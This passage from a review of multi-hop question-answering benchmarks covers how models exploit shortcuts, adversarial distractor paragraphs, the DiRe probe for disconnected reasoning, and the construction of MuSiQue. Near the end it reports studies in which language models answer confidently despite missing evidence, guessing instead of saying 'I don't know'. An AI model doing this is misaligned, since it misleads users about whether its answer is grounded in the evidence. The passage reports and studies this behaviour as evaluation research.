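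These results fit the count by Yang and colleagues better than they seem. Bridge questions make up about 80% of the development set, so if 8% of them are single-hop, about 6% of all questions are, which matches the earlier figure. The two groups disagree about the 61% of bridge questions with weak distractors or redundant evidence. Yang and colleagues judged what a question asks for, whereas Min and colleagues judged how little a reader needs to answer it when given the ten paragraphs.

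In *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, Jiang and Bansal (2019) looked for a narrower shortcut, in which a reader finds the answer by matching a few keywords from the question. They found it in 26 of 50 bridge questions. One question asks what the father of the goalkeeper Kasper Schmeichel was voted by the IFFHS, a football statistics body, in 1992. A reader can search the paragraphs for "voted", "IFFHS" and "1992" and find "World's Best Goalkeeper" without learning who the father is.

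They also recommend that the last step of a question contain little detail, and cite the Corliss Archer question as a good example. "What government position" offers few keywords to match, and a distractor could easily mention someone else's position. Min and colleagues use the same question to illustrate weak distractors. Both are right, since the question is well written but none of its eight distractors describes another actress in government. Whether the question needs two paragraphs depends on which other paragraphs the reader receives.

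Comparison questions are harder to answer from one paragraph. Min and colleagues sorted them with automatic rules and scored single-paragraph BERT on each group.

| Group | Share | Example | Answer F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always needs both paragraphs | 45% | Which of two writers was born first | 54.46 |
| Sometimes needs both | 36% | Whether *Hot Rod* and *Memory of Our People* are both magazines | 56.16 |
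| Needs only one | 17% | Which of two writers was from England | 70.54 |

If *Hot Rod* were not a magazine, one paragraph would be enough to answer "no". The question about England has the same flaw as the earlier one about Iron Maiden and AC/DC. Scores of 54 and 56 are close to chance, so they are weak evidence that the reader can answer these questions, though they add about 10 points to its overall F1.

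### Single sentences, and no documents at all

In *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, Chen and Durrett (2019) used models that score single sentences rather than whole paragraphs. The models score each sentence separately against the question and pick the highest-scoring one, which counts as correct if it contains the answer.

| Benchmark | Random sentence | Simple model | Stronger model |
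|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 5.4% | 45.4% | 57.2% |
| WikiHop | 6.5% | 60.9% | 66.1% |
| SQuAD | 22.1% | 70.0% | 88.0% |

Each question in WikiHop, another multi-hop benchmark, gives an entity and a relation, such as a person and "employer", and the system chooses the answer from a list of candidates. SQuAD questions rarely need more than one sentence, so scores on SQuAD show how well a single-paragraph model does on a task that suits it.

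Finding the right sentence is easier than giving the answer, because a sentence may contain several plausible answers. The 57.2% may therefore overstate how many HotpotQA questions one sentence can answer. But the networks were small and lacked BERT's pretraining, so a stronger model would probably find the right sentence more often. One example asks for the head-office city of the hotel company to which the Oberoi family belongs. The sentence "The Oberoi Group is a hotel company with its head office in Delhi" repeats so much of the question that a reader needs no other sentence.

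Chen and Durrett then tested a no-context baseline, which receives only the question and the candidate answers. On WikiHop it chose correctly 59.70% of the time, compared with 56.00% for one published system that read the documents and 64.80% for the best one they list. In one example, only one candidate is an organisation that could employ anyone, so the question about an employer can be answered without the documents by picking that candidate.

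HotpotQA does not normally offer candidate answers, but a multiple-choice version adds nine entities drawn at random from the supplied documents to each correct answer. On this version, the no-context baseline reached 68.01%. Two models that also read the documents reached 68.75% and 70.01%, so reading added at most 2 points for these two. A third model, which learned to copy answers from the text and used the candidates only at test time, reached 76.01%.

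The 68.01% score does not carry over to ordinary HotpotQA, because random wrong options are easy to rule out. But the ten supplied paragraphs can also work like a list of options. In the bonobo question, only one candidate answer in them is an animal.

Chen and Durrett advise benchmark builders to run a sentence-by-sentence model on new multi-hop questions and, if the questions are multiple-choice, to check whether a model scores well without the context.

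### Trying to repair the distractors

If 35% of bridge questions are easy only because of their distractors, better distractors should make them harder. Min and colleagues took the 50 paragraphs most similar to each question and kept the eight that single-paragraph BERT rated most likely to contain the answer. Fewer than 10% of these had been among the original distractors. In another version, they first filtered the 50 by entity type so that the distractors would describe the same type of thing as the gold paragraphs.

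| Distractors in the test | Trained on original distractors | Trained on new distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.08 | 59.12 |
| Chosen to fool the model | 46.84 | 60.10 |
| Also filtered by entity type | 40.73 | 58.42 |

The new distractors cut F1 by 20 points, but retraining recovered 13. The retrained model still reads one paragraph at a time, so none of the recovery can come from connecting facts across paragraphs. The model is also unlikely to have merely learned to spot the new distractors, because it scores 58 to 60 on all three versions. The distractors still came from a search on the question's own words, and for the bonobo question that search would probably return more nature reserves before any other ape.

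Jiang and Bansal wrote fake paragraphs instead of searching for real ones. Their method, AddDoc, starts from the gold paragraph that contains the answer. One question depends on the headquarters of the company where the singer Sachin Warrier was a software engineer. The company is Tata Consultancy Services and the answer is Mumbai. AddDoc works as follows:

1. It replaces the answer with a similar word, here changing "Mumbai" to "Delhi".
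2. It replaces the company's name with a random Wikipedia title, here "Valencia Street Circuit". Otherwise the fake paragraph would contradict the real one.
3. It puts the result in place of an original distractor, so the reader now also finds an Indian IT company called Valencia Street Circuit Limited with its headquarters in Delhi.
4. It adds the real paragraph that belongs to the borrowed title, so that a model cannot recognise fakes by titles that appear only once.

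A reader that only looks for a headquarters now finds two candidates and needs Warrier's own paragraph to choose the right company. Jiang and Bansal checked 50 of the altered examples and found none in which a fake paragraph made the original answer wrong. They left comparison questions unchanged.

The paper reports exact match because a wrong answer such as "World's Best Defender" would get an F1 of 0.67 against the correct "World's Best Goalkeeper". Its baseline has the same design as HotpotQA's 2018 baseline. The paper also introduces a two-step reader that focuses on a different part of the question at each step.

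| Reader | Normal training, original test | Normal training, AddDoc test | AddDoc training, AddDoc test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42.32 | 26.67 | 37.65 |
| Baseline, also trained to find supporting facts | 43.12 | 34.00 | 44.65 |
| Two-step reader | 47.68 | 34.71 | 40.72 |
| Two-step reader, also trained to find supporting facts | 46.41 | 32.30 | 46.87 |

The baseline lost over a third of its exact-match score when tested with fake paragraphs. In 96.3% of the cases where it switched from a right answer to a wrong one, the new answer overlapped a fake paragraph. It had clearly relied on keyword matches for many questions. Training on fake paragraphs recovered most of the loss, but the reason is less clear than in Min and colleagues' experiment because these readers can combine paragraphs. They may have learned to do so, but they may also have learned to detect fakes, which can contain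 mistakes. For example, one fake paragraph places a company's headquarters in "Delhi, Maharashtra", although Delhi is not in that state.

Some questions can be answered from one paragraph no matter which distractors are added. For "Who produced the film that was Jennifer Kent's directorial debut?", one paragraph says that *The Babadook* was Kent's debut as director and names its producers. Any distractor that offered a competing answer would have to be false.

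### Later language models

AddDoc stopped working within a few years. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler, 2024) tested it on three open-weight language models without special training on HotpotQA. Llama-2-70B scored 53.9 F1 on the original questions and 54.6 with the fake paragraphs, and the other two models' scores did not fall either.

A further test added fake paragraphs that together lead to a wrong answer. One question asks who created the 2003 remake of a 1983 vehicular combat game by Bally Midway. The game is *Spy Hunter*, and the answer is Adam Dawes. One added paragraph describes *Road Blaster*, a 1983 vehicular combat game by Atari, and another credits its 2003 remake to Jonathan Fields. GPT-4 answered "Jonathan Fields". Across the test, F1 fell from 77.2 to 52.7 for GPT-3.5 and from 67.7 to 53.2 for Llama-2-70B. GPT-4 lost 14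 points when there were four fake paragraphs.

This weakness differs from that of single-paragraph BERT. Fake paragraphs hurt the three open-weight models more when the paragraphs formed a connected chain than when they came from unrelated chains. A model that used only the answer paragraph should not be affected by the connection. These models were probably following chains but missing details such as "Bally Midway". GPT-3.5 did not show this pattern.

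*REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested three recent models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max) on 300 questions with Bhuiya and colleagues' false chains. The models averaged 87.8% accuracy, compared with 81.2% on 300 ordinary HotpotQA questions. False chains therefore no longer seem to do much harm, although the two sets contain different questions.

On the ordinary questions, Tao and colleagues also removed the supporting sentences from one gold paragraph at a time. Accuracy fell from 81.2% to 69.7%, while removing a similar amount of background text left it at 81.5%. When a model had answered a question correctly with the full text, removing the supporting sentences made its answer wrong only 16.6% of the time.

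Shortcuts are unlikely to explain most of this result, although it resembles that of the student experiment. The 16.6% is an average over removing the sentences of each of the two gold paragraphs. Even if all of the losses came from removing the sentences that state the answer, about two-thirds of the correct answers would have survived that removal. A model reading one paragraph cannot copy an answer that has been removed from it. The models probably remembered many of the answers, and may have found others by guessing on comparison questions or using the sentences left in the same paragraph.

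### Does a high one-paragraph score mean that other readers do not reason?

Single-paragraph BERT shows that a system can reach an F1 of 67 in the few-document setting without combining paragraphs. It doesn't show how other systems reach similar scores, since a model that connects the facts could answer the same questions correctly.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Do Multi-hop Readers Dream of Reasoning Chains?*, trained and tested each reader model twice on HotpotQA's non-comparison questions, once with only the gold paragraph that contains the answer and once with both gold paragraphs in the intended order.

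| Reader | Answer paragraph only | Both paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 baseline design | 70.00 | 70.75 |
| The same with co-matching | 70.23 | 74.26 |
| BERT | 77.86 | 79.15 |
| BERT with co-matching | – | 80.77 |

The standard readers gained about 1 point from the other gold paragraph. Co-matching, which compares the answer paragraph with both the question and the other gold paragraph, raised the gain to 3 or 4 points. Co-matching added almost nothing to the baseline when it received the answer paragraph twice, so the larger model alone does not explain the gain. The other paragraph therefore contains useful information that the standard readers mostly failed to use.

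This test probably understates the value of the other paragraph, which in a bridge question mainly identifies the person or thing to look up. A reader given only the answer paragraph no longer has to work that out. With just the bonobo paragraph, the reader only has to find the former name, and the Lomako paragraph would add nothing.

### The same reader on all of Wikipedia

Min and colleagues suggest making questions require several paragraphs by using stronger distractors or a very large collection such as all of Wikipedia. They tested single-paragraph BERT on paragraphs retrieved from HotpotQA's full-wiki corpus with the same kind of word-matching search as the 2018 baseline.

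| What single-paragraph BERT received | Answer F1 |
|---|---|
| Two gold paragraphs and eight distractors | 67.08 |
| 10 search results | 38.40 |
| 500 search results | 39.12 |
| 500 search results and the gold paragraphs | 53.12 |

The other rows suggest that the fall from 67 to 38 on the open corpus comes mostly from the search, rather than from the reader's inability to reason across paragraphs. Retrieving 500 paragraphs instead of 10 added less than a point, presumably because the extra gold paragraphs came with hundreds of others that could mislead the reader. Putting the gold paragraphs among the 500 added 14 points. The other 14 points of the gap to 67.08 come from having 500 competing paragraphs instead of eight.

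Unlike single-paragraph BERT, DecompRC is designed to answer one part of a question and use the result in the next. Combining its bridge and comparison scores gives an F1 of 70.6 in the few-document setting and 43.3 on full wiki, a drop of 27 points, compared with 29 for single-paragraph BERT. DecompRC's lead grew only from 3.5 points to 4.9, so the low full-wiki scores barely distinguish a reader that can connect paragraphs from one that cannot. On full wiki, both systems depended on a search that often missed the evidence.

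The score of 53.12 also shows that a large number of distractors does not by itself block shortcuts, and Min and colleagues conclude that even 500 are too few to force multi-hop reasoning. About 10 of the 53 points probably come from near-chance guesses on comparison questions, but the model still answered many bridge questions from one paragraph with 500 distractors present.

The weak-distractor questions, 35% of the bridge questions, may become multi-hop in an open corpus. Wikipedia has many actresses who held government positions, so a system has to find out who played Corliss Archer. Redundant-evidence questions stay single-hop in any corpus. For example, a search for Kaiser Ventures by name should find its founder however many other paragraphs there are. These questions and the 8% that were single-hop from the start make up about a third of bridge questions, and they need only one paragraph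 in either setting.

Samadi and Rafiei (2023), in *Performance Prediction for Multi-hop Questions*, found two-paragraph questions that can be answered from one paragraph while studying search over a full corpus. One asks who used the stage name Aladin and helped organisations as a consultant. The article on Eenasul Fateh gives the stage name and mentions a former career as a management consultant, so the other gold paragraph, on management consulting in general, is unnecessary.

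They also estimated how often a system needs one gold paragraph to find the other, counting two texts as related if they share a term that occurs in fewer than one in a thousand documents. In 63% of the development questions, the question was related to both gold paragraphs and the paragraphs were related to each other. Only about 19% had the pure bridge pattern, in which the question is related to just one of the paragraphs. The test is loose, since a term that rare can still occur in almost 5,000 paragraphs of a five-million-paragraph corpus. The result suggests that the question often contains some clue to the second paragraph, though a search engine may rank that paragraph far down.

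Some comparison questions also need only one paragraph, so the retriever in *Learning to Retrieve Reasoning Paths over Wikipedia Graph for Question Answering* sometimes stopped after one. It returned both gold paragraphs for 83.5% of comparison questions, compared with 90.6% for an earlier system. Yet its answers were better, with an exact match of 70.5 against 61.7. A system that skips a gold paragraph it doesn't need scores lower on measures of whether a search found all of them.

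Recent benchmark builders have used the one-document test to filter questions. *AgentHop* (2026), a benchmark of questions that follow citations between scientific papers, gives three language models a multiple-choice version of each question with only the starting paper or only the final one. It discards questions that the models can answer this way. The prompt tells the models to pick the closest option if none fits well, so the filter may also discard some sound questions that the models guessed correctly. The filter can remove questions with redundant evidence as well as those with weak answer options, but it tests only two papers, so a third paper could still be enough to answer a question.

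## The DiRe probe: how much of a score comes from unconnected facts

Single-paragraph BERT's F1 of 67 does not explain how models that see all ten paragraphs at once get their answers. In *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) tried to find out by removing some of the evidence and testing the same model again. They estimated that XLNet, a strong language model of the time, earned about 54 of its 72 points without connecting the two facts.

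### The DiRe condition

"DiRe" is short for disconnected reasoning. The example question in the paper is which country became independent when the Cold War started. One supplied fact is that the Cold War started in 1947, and another is that India became independent in 1947. A reader that connects the facts uses the year in the first to select the second. But only one of the supplied facts mentions a country becoming independent, so a reader can answer "India" without knowing when the Cold War began.

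Such a reader can also get full marks for naming the supporting facts. It looks for a fact about the start of the Cold War and, separately, a fact about independence, and returns both. Its answer and supporting-fact scores on HotpotQA can therefore be the same as those of a reader that matched the years.

Trivedi and colleagues set only a minimum requirement for multi-hop reasoning, because what counts as good reasoning depends on the question. Information from at least one needed fact must influence how the reader selects or uses another. A model fails this requirement on a question, or "meets the DiRe condition", if the gold facts can be divided into two non-empty parts, F1 and F2, so that a trivial combination of two outputs gives the right result. The model produces one output from the supplied text without F1 and the other from the text without F2. For answers, the trivial combination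 keeps whichever answer the model is more confident in. For supporting facts, it merges the two lists.

The model sees only part of the evidence in each run, and the two runs cannot affect each other. If combining their outputs still gives the right result, the model did not need to see the gold facts together.

### Running the probe

HotpotQA questions have two gold paragraphs, so there is only one way to divide them. Trivedi and colleagues treat whole paragraphs as the facts because they found the benchmark's sentence labels too noisy. For each question, the probe works as follows:

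1. Remove the first gold paragraph and run the model on the other nine.
2. Put it back, remove the second gold paragraph and run the model again.
3. Keep the answer with the higher confidence score.
4. Score that answer against the reference answer.

In the Cold War example, the run without the fact about India mentions no country that gained independence, so the model's confidence should be low. The run without the Cold War fact still mentions India. If the model answers "India" with more confidence in the second run than in the first, the probe counts the question as correct.

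There are 2^(n−1) − 1 ways to divide n gold paragraphs into two groups: three for a three-step question and seven for a four-step one. The probe uses the division on which the model scores highest, because a model that skips any one connection has not followed the whole chain.

The probe can also reward answers that the model gets wrong in the ordinary test. To exclude these, Trivedi and colleagues take the lower of the two scores for each question and then average:

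DiRe score = average over questions of min(s, p)

Here s is the model's score on the question with all ten paragraphs, and p is its score on the probe. Suppose a model scores 1, 0.5 and 0 on three questions, and 1, 0 and 1 on their probes. Its ordinary average is 0.5. Its probe average is 0.67, which is too large to be a part of 0.5. The smaller of s and p for each question is 1, 0 and 0, and the average of these is the DiRe score, 0.33. The remaining 0.17 is the part credited to connecting facts.

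A model trained on complete evidence might behave oddly when a paragraph is missing, so Trivedi and colleagues also ran the probe after training their models further on 1% and on 5% of the probe questions. The results barely changed, and the published figures average the three versions.

They also checked the probe on a version of XLNet that, like single-paragraph BERT, reads one paragraph at a time. Each of the ten paragraphs appears in at least one of the two probe runs, so the better of the two results should match the best of all ten. The probe should therefore attribute the whole score to disconnected reasoning, and it attributed almost all of it.

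### XLNet and the 2018 baseline

XLNet had an answer F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA when given all ten paragraphs. By the probe's estimate, 17.5 of those points came from connecting facts, roughly the same as for the much simpler 2018 baseline, which had a total score of about 60 in a reimplementation. On a stricter measure that combines the answer with the choice of supporting paragraphs, XLNet beat the baseline by 14 points, but only 3 of those points came from connecting facts. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that most of the apparent progress in multi-hop reading came from better disconnected reasoning.

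A high supporting-fact score is weak evidence that a model connected the facts. XLNet trained directly on the probe questions reached an F1 of 91.2 for identifying the supporting paragraphs and 75.7 for the supporting sentences, although it never received both gold paragraphs in the same run.

The one-paragraph XLNet scored 67.4 on the ordinary test, 4.5 points below the full model. By that comparison, reading the paragraphs together added 4.5 points, whereas the probe's estimate for connected reasoning is 17.5. Both figures can be right, because the full model may have connected facts on questions that a one-paragraph reader can answer another way. Some of the 17.5 may also come from errors in the probe. Confidence scores from separate runs may not be comparable, and when the wrong answer gets the higher score, the probe counts the question as connected reasoning even if the model would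 have answered it from one paragraph.

### Requiring the reader to notice that a fact is missing

If a reader never uses the Cold War date, it will answer "India" just as readily when the date is missing. Trivedi and colleagues used this to make HotpotQA harder to answer by disconnected reasoning. Their transformation, which they call contrastive support sufficiency, replaces each question with a group of three:

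| Version | What the reader receives | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Both gold paragraphs and seven distractors | "Sufficient", with the answer |
| First fact missing | The second gold paragraph and eight distractors | "Insufficient" |
| Second fact missing | The first gold paragraph and eight distractors | "Insufficient" |

The complete version omits one random distractor so that all three versions have nine paragraphs and the reader cannot use length to tell them apart. If the reader gets any of the three sufficiency labels wrong, as it would by always predicting "sufficient", it scores zero for the whole group. Otherwise it gets its usual score on the complete version.

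In the Cold War example, removing the Cold War fact leaves another fact about a war that began in 1950. A disconnected reader may take this as the start of the war in question, keep India as the country and classify the evidence as sufficient. A reader that compares the years will detect that 1950 does not match 1947.

To estimate how high a model can score on a benchmark through disconnected reasoning, Trivedi and colleagues trained XLNet on the benchmark's probe version. Its answer F1 was 59.8 for the original HotpotQA and 40.7 for the transformed version. The 59.8 underestimates how high disconnected reasoning can score, because the one-paragraph XLNet reached 67.4 on the original. But that model's score also fell on the transformed version, to 44.1. Its drop of 23 points is close to the probe's 19, so the size of the drop seems reliable.

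A score of 40.7 is still high. A model can partly pass the sufficiency test without connecting any facts, by judging separately whether each paragraph looks necessary and checking that two do. The one-paragraph XLNet did this.

The transformation lowered the score that disconnected reasoning could reach by more than adding fake paragraphs did. On the measure that combines the answer with supporting sentences, disconnected reasoning could reach 47 with Jiang and Bansal's AddDoc paragraphs, 36 with the transformation, and 33 with both.

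Grading in groups of three does not explain the drop. Getting three labels right is harder than getting one answer right, which could lower scores by itself, so Trivedi and colleagues also tested groups of three complete versions, each missing a different random distractor. Requiring all three to be right barely lowered XLNet's score.

Wrong labels are a more serious concern. One question asks which genre of music Dusty Drake and Joe Diffie both sing. A distractor about a song calls Diffie a country artist, so the evidence is still sufficient after Diffie's own paragraph is removed, and a perfect reader would be marked wrong. Workers checked one random distractor for each of 115 questions and found such a replacement in 2. From this rate, Trivedi and colleagues estimated that wrong labels would lower a person's score by about 6 points, compared with the 18 points of exact match that their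 models lost. But with only 115 questions, the true rate could be as high as 6%, which would give a loss of about 18 points under their formula. The check makes it likely, though not certain, that wrong labels don't explain most of the drop.

### What the probe can get wrong

The probe unfairly penalises a model that learned the missing fact in training, as Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge. A model that learned when the Cold War began can read about India's independence, match the two years and answer correctly. The probe counts this answer as disconnected, even though the model connected two facts, because one of them came from training. This mattered less for the models of 2020 than for current ones, which have learned a great deal from Wikipedia.

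The transformation reduces this problem because a model that connects facts should be better at noticing that one is missing. It does not remove the problem, since a model that already knows the missing date may reasonably consider the evidence sufficient. The instructions therefore have to say that only the supplied text counts.

Tao and colleagues give an idea of how much memory matters. They rewrote 73 MuSiQue questions and tested three recent models on each version, removing one needed piece of evidence at a time. The last column shows how often removing evidence made a correct answer wrong.

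| Version of the questions | Accuracy with all the evidence | Correct answers lost when evidence is removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.9% | 23.3% |
| Invented names, rewritten evidence | 93.0% | 57.9% |
| The same, with false paths to other answers | 82.8% | 91.3% |

The models answered the rewritten questions almost as well as the originals, but depended on the evidence much more. Memory probably explains much of the change from 23% to 58%, but perhaps not all of it, because the rewriting also spread some facts over several sentences. The further rise to 91% came from adding complete chains that lead to wrong answers, which suggests that many answers had stayed correct because only one candidate fitted the question.

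*XHotpotQA* (2026), a cross-lingual version of HotpotQA, addresses memory more directly. It proposes testing a model with both gold paragraphs, with each one alone and with neither, then subtracting the best of the three partial scores from the score with both. The score with neither paragraph measures how well the model does from memory and guessing. The paper treats a positive difference as evidence that the model benefits from having both paragraphs, but not as proof of faithful reasoning.

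Even without memory, the probe shows what a model does when a fact is missing, and the model may behave differently when the fact is there. It might use the Cold War date whenever it has it, and otherwise choose the only country that gained independence. The probe would count this model's answer as disconnected. Questions with redundant evidence cause the same problem, since a model that uses both paragraphs of the Kaiser Ventures question would also get it right from one. XLNet's 54 points are therefore better understood as what it could have earned without connecting the facts, since the probe doesn't show how it earned them when it had both.

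The probe also needs a benchmark that labels the gold paragraphs, and it relies on those labels being complete. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* used a language model to check individual steps of MuSiQue questions. The search had missed the gold paragraph in 3,129 steps, and in 15% of these another returned passage contained the needed fact. That is far more than the 1.7% in the HotpotQA check, although a search is more likely than a random choice of distractor to return such a passage.

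Finally, the probe detects only one kind of bad reasoning. A reader that matched "1947" in two places and returned the nearest country would pass, because it used information from one fact to choose the other. It might do so without identifying that the question is about the start of the Cold War.

### Missing-evidence tests on language models

Bhuiya and colleagues ran the probe questions on Llama-2-13B without training it on HotpotQA. The model had an answer F1 of 68.7 on 4,174 ordinary questions and 44.2 on 5,000 probe examples with a gold paragraph missing. They did not take the question-by-question minimum, so these figures do not give a share of the score that can be compared with XLNet's. The scores do show that language models can answer many HotpotQA questions without all the evidence.

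The same paper tested whether the model could answer the separate steps of 1,000 questions. The model got 10.7% of the questions right despite failing at least one step. These made up about a fifth of its correct answers, compared with close to half for earlier models trained on HotpotQA. On another 25% of the questions, it answered both steps correctly but got the whole question wrong. Ordinary scores can therefore hide both shortcuts and failures to combine facts.

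The clearest evidence that language models use shortcuts comes from invented facts. For *NeoQA*, Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write fictional news stories and multiple-choice questions about them, so no model could fill in missing facts from memory. Each question included an "unanswerable" option. Models had the most trouble when an article still gave the answer but the articles identifying the bridge entity were missing. Depending on the model, 70% to 91% of errors in this case came from choosing the answer that the complete evidence supports instead of "unanswerable". The DiRe condition describes this behaviour.

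Guessing may account for part of this result. GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, answered 53.6% of NeoQA's multi-hop questions correctly without seeing any articles, compared with 25% expected by chance. This may be because GPT-4o wrote correct options that another language model finds more plausible than the wrong ones. With complete evidence, GPT-4 Turbo answered 88% of the multi-hop questions correctly, but it recognised incomplete evidence only 25.3% of the time.

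Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, ran a test much like the sufficiency transformation on 39 open-weight models. The multi-hop part has 1,000 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, another benchmark built from Wikipedia. Each question appears once with complete evidence and once with an irrelevant fact in place of a key one. The models were told to use only the supplied text and to reply "I don't know" if it was insufficient.

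| Model | Correct with complete evidence | Answered anyway with a fact missing | Right on both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning | 84.0% | 32.2% | 55.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 82.1% | 37.2% | 50.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 84.5% | 38.8% | 49.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, without reasoning | 83.9% | 41.3% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, with reasoning | 86.1% | 79.1% | 16.6% |

The five models' scores are within 4 points of each other when the evidence is complete, but nearly 40 points apart when the models must also detect that a fact is missing. The best of all 39 models gets both versions right for 55% of the questions. Across this test and three others in the paper, 35 of the 39 models answered when the evidence was insufficient much more often than they refused when it was sufficient.

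The third column includes wrong answers and answers from memory as well as disconnected reasoning. Zhang and colleagues found that every model sometimes gave the correct answer without the evidence for it, and within most model families the larger models did this more often. Answering without the evidence can also be a failure to follow instructions, which may be why Qwen3.6-27B does so much worse with reasoning turned on. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models learn to guess when training rewards correct answers and treats "I don't know" as a mistake.

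Models can do better when asked to judge the evidence. *Knowing What's Missing* (2025) found that language models correctly identify missing factual links in multi-hop questions, such as the location of a company's headquarters, but struggle to tell whether the evidence is sufficient when that depends on an inference. A model that answers without a needed fact may therefore notice the gap if the prompt asks about it.

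Training can also help, and it usually works best when each question appears with both complete and incomplete evidence, as in the sufficiency transformation. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on such pairs, the share of multi-hop questions it got right on both versions rose from 30% to 61%. In another run, all the complete examples came from multi-hop questions and all the incomplete ones from single-paragraph questions. The model then answered 63% of the multi-hop questions that lacked a fact and refused 62% of the single-paragraph questions that had complete evidence, apparently because it had learned to recognise the type of question instead of checking the evidence. The same mismatched examples raised the share of multi-hop questions that the smaller Qwen3-4B got right on both versions from 32.9% to 45.5%, but paired examples raised it to 60.5%.

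*Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) extends the pairs to four levels of evidence for each question. The first two are insufficient, the third is just sufficient, and the fourth adds redundant or harmless text. The model should refuse at the first two levels and answer at the others. *FactCG* (2025) adapts the analysis by Trivedi and colleagues to models that check whether a document supports a claim. It compares the models' verdicts on sufficient and insufficient sets of sentences.

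## MuSiQue: a few-document benchmark built to block shortcuts

The sufficiency transformation made HotpotQA harder to answer without connecting facts, but it left the questions as crowd workers had written them. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark with new questions, which keeps the few-document setting and is designed to make shortcuts fail. A model that reads one paragraph at a time reached an answer F1 of 32.0 on MuSiQue and 64.8 on HotpotQA. A benchmark can therefore block many shortcuts without making the system search a large corpus, although later tests suggest that some shortcuts remain.

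### When guessing pays better than reasoning

Trivedi and colleagues start from what a model can gain by skipping steps. Suppose a model answers each step correctly with probability p when it uses the earlier answers and r when it ignores them. If the steps are independent, a model that works through all k of them succeeds with probability at most p^k. A model that skips to the last step succeeds with probability up to r, however long the chain is. The table uses the invented values p = 0.8 and r = 0.6.

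| Steps (k) | Working through every step (p^k) | Guessing from the last step (r) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.60 |

On three-step questions, a model can already do better by taking a shortcut than by working through every step. When the final answer is easy to guess, adding steps makes a question a worse test of reasoning, because it makes the full chain harder to work through without making the answer harder to guess.

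The benchmark therefore needs r to be below p^k, preferably far below it, because a model can combine the two routes. With r = 0.6, a model that could detect when its chain had failed and then guessed would get the three-step question right with probability 0.51 + 0.49 × 0.6, or about 0.80. With r = 0.1, guessing would add only about 5 percentage points to the 51%.

### The MuSiQue condition

To keep r low, Trivedi and colleagues require that a strong trained model M fail in two situations. Let q_i be one step of the question, a_i its answer and C the supplied paragraphs. Where step i depends on the answer to step j, let q_i^(m_j) be step i with that answer masked out. The question meets the MuSiQue condition if

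M(q_i^(m_j); C) ≠ a_i for every step i that depends on a step j, and

M(q_i; ∅) ≠ a_i for every step i.

The first line means that the model cannot answer a step if it has the paragraphs but not the earlier answer. The second means that it cannot answer any step without the paragraphs, for instance by recalling the answer from memory.

One HotpotQA question that fails the first test asks about the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*, Kurt Vonnegut. The supplied paragraphs mention only one person best known for a satirical novel, so a reader can find the book even with Vonnegut's name masked. In a better question, the last step asks only which novel the author is best known for, and the paragraphs mention three people known for novels, so the reader has to know which author the question means.

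Whether a question meets the condition also depends on the model M and the set of paragraphs C. A stronger model might find a clue that M missed, and a different set of paragraphs might leave only one candidate answer.

### How the pipeline works

HotpotQA's workers wrote whole questions from pairs of paragraphs. Trivedi and colleagues worked in the other direction, from single-step questions to longer ones:

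1. They collected single-hop questions from five datasets based on Wikipedia, including SQuAD. To remove likely annotation errors, they dropped any question on which all five of their trained models scored zero.
2. They paired questions where the answer to one is a named entity that the other mentions. "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) goes with "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba).
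3. They applied what they call the disconnection filter. Longformer, a language model for long inputs, tried to answer the opening question without any paragraph, and the closing question with the linking entity masked and ten paragraphs supplied. They kept a pair only if the model did badly on both.
4. They joined the surviving pairs into questions of two to four steps. Some are simple chains, and in others two branches meet.
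5. They divided the questions so that no training question shares a single-hop question, a single-hop answer or a gold paragraph with a development or test question.
6. They added distractors until each question had 20 paragraphs. The search query joined the single-hop questions with the intermediate answers removed, and the search covered only gold paragraphs from the pool of single-hop questions.
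7. They had 17 selected crowd workers turn each chain into one question, such as "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" The workers also rejected the 8% of pairs in which the two mentions were not the same entity.

This produced 24,814 questions, of which 2,417 are in the development set and 2,459 in the test set.

The disconnection filter, a check that HotpotQA lacked, kept 74.5% of opening questions but only 26.5% of closing ones. Most closing questions could therefore be answered without the entity meant to link them to the opening question.

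The finished benchmark does not fully meet the condition. To save effort, the filter checked only the opening questions for whether a model could answer them without the paragraphs. Trivedi and colleagues also calculated that repeating the filter on the development set with models trained on MuSiQue itself would keep 87.7% of the opening questions and 79.0% of the closing ones. The newly trained models could therefore get around the intended dependency in about a fifth of the closing questions.

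### Comparison with HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA

Trivedi and colleagues ran the same tests on MuSiQue, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, a 2020 benchmark that also has a few-document version. 2WikiMultihopQA combines Wikipedia passages with relations from Wikidata, a database of linked facts, and its builders wrote a limited set of rules for composing its questions. According to Zarrinkia and colleagues, each question comes with ten paragraphs, of which two or four are gold. Some questions chain two relations, some compare two entities, some require the reader to infer a relation the text does not state, and others combine a chain with a comparison. For the last type, *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (Chu, Damm and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of which film has the director born first, *Please Give* or *Moonstruck*, where the reader has to find both directors and then compare their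 birth dates.

The models in the table trained on 20,000 questions from each benchmark, and all scores are answer F1.

| Who or what answered | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, most frequent of three answers | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| One-paragraph model | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
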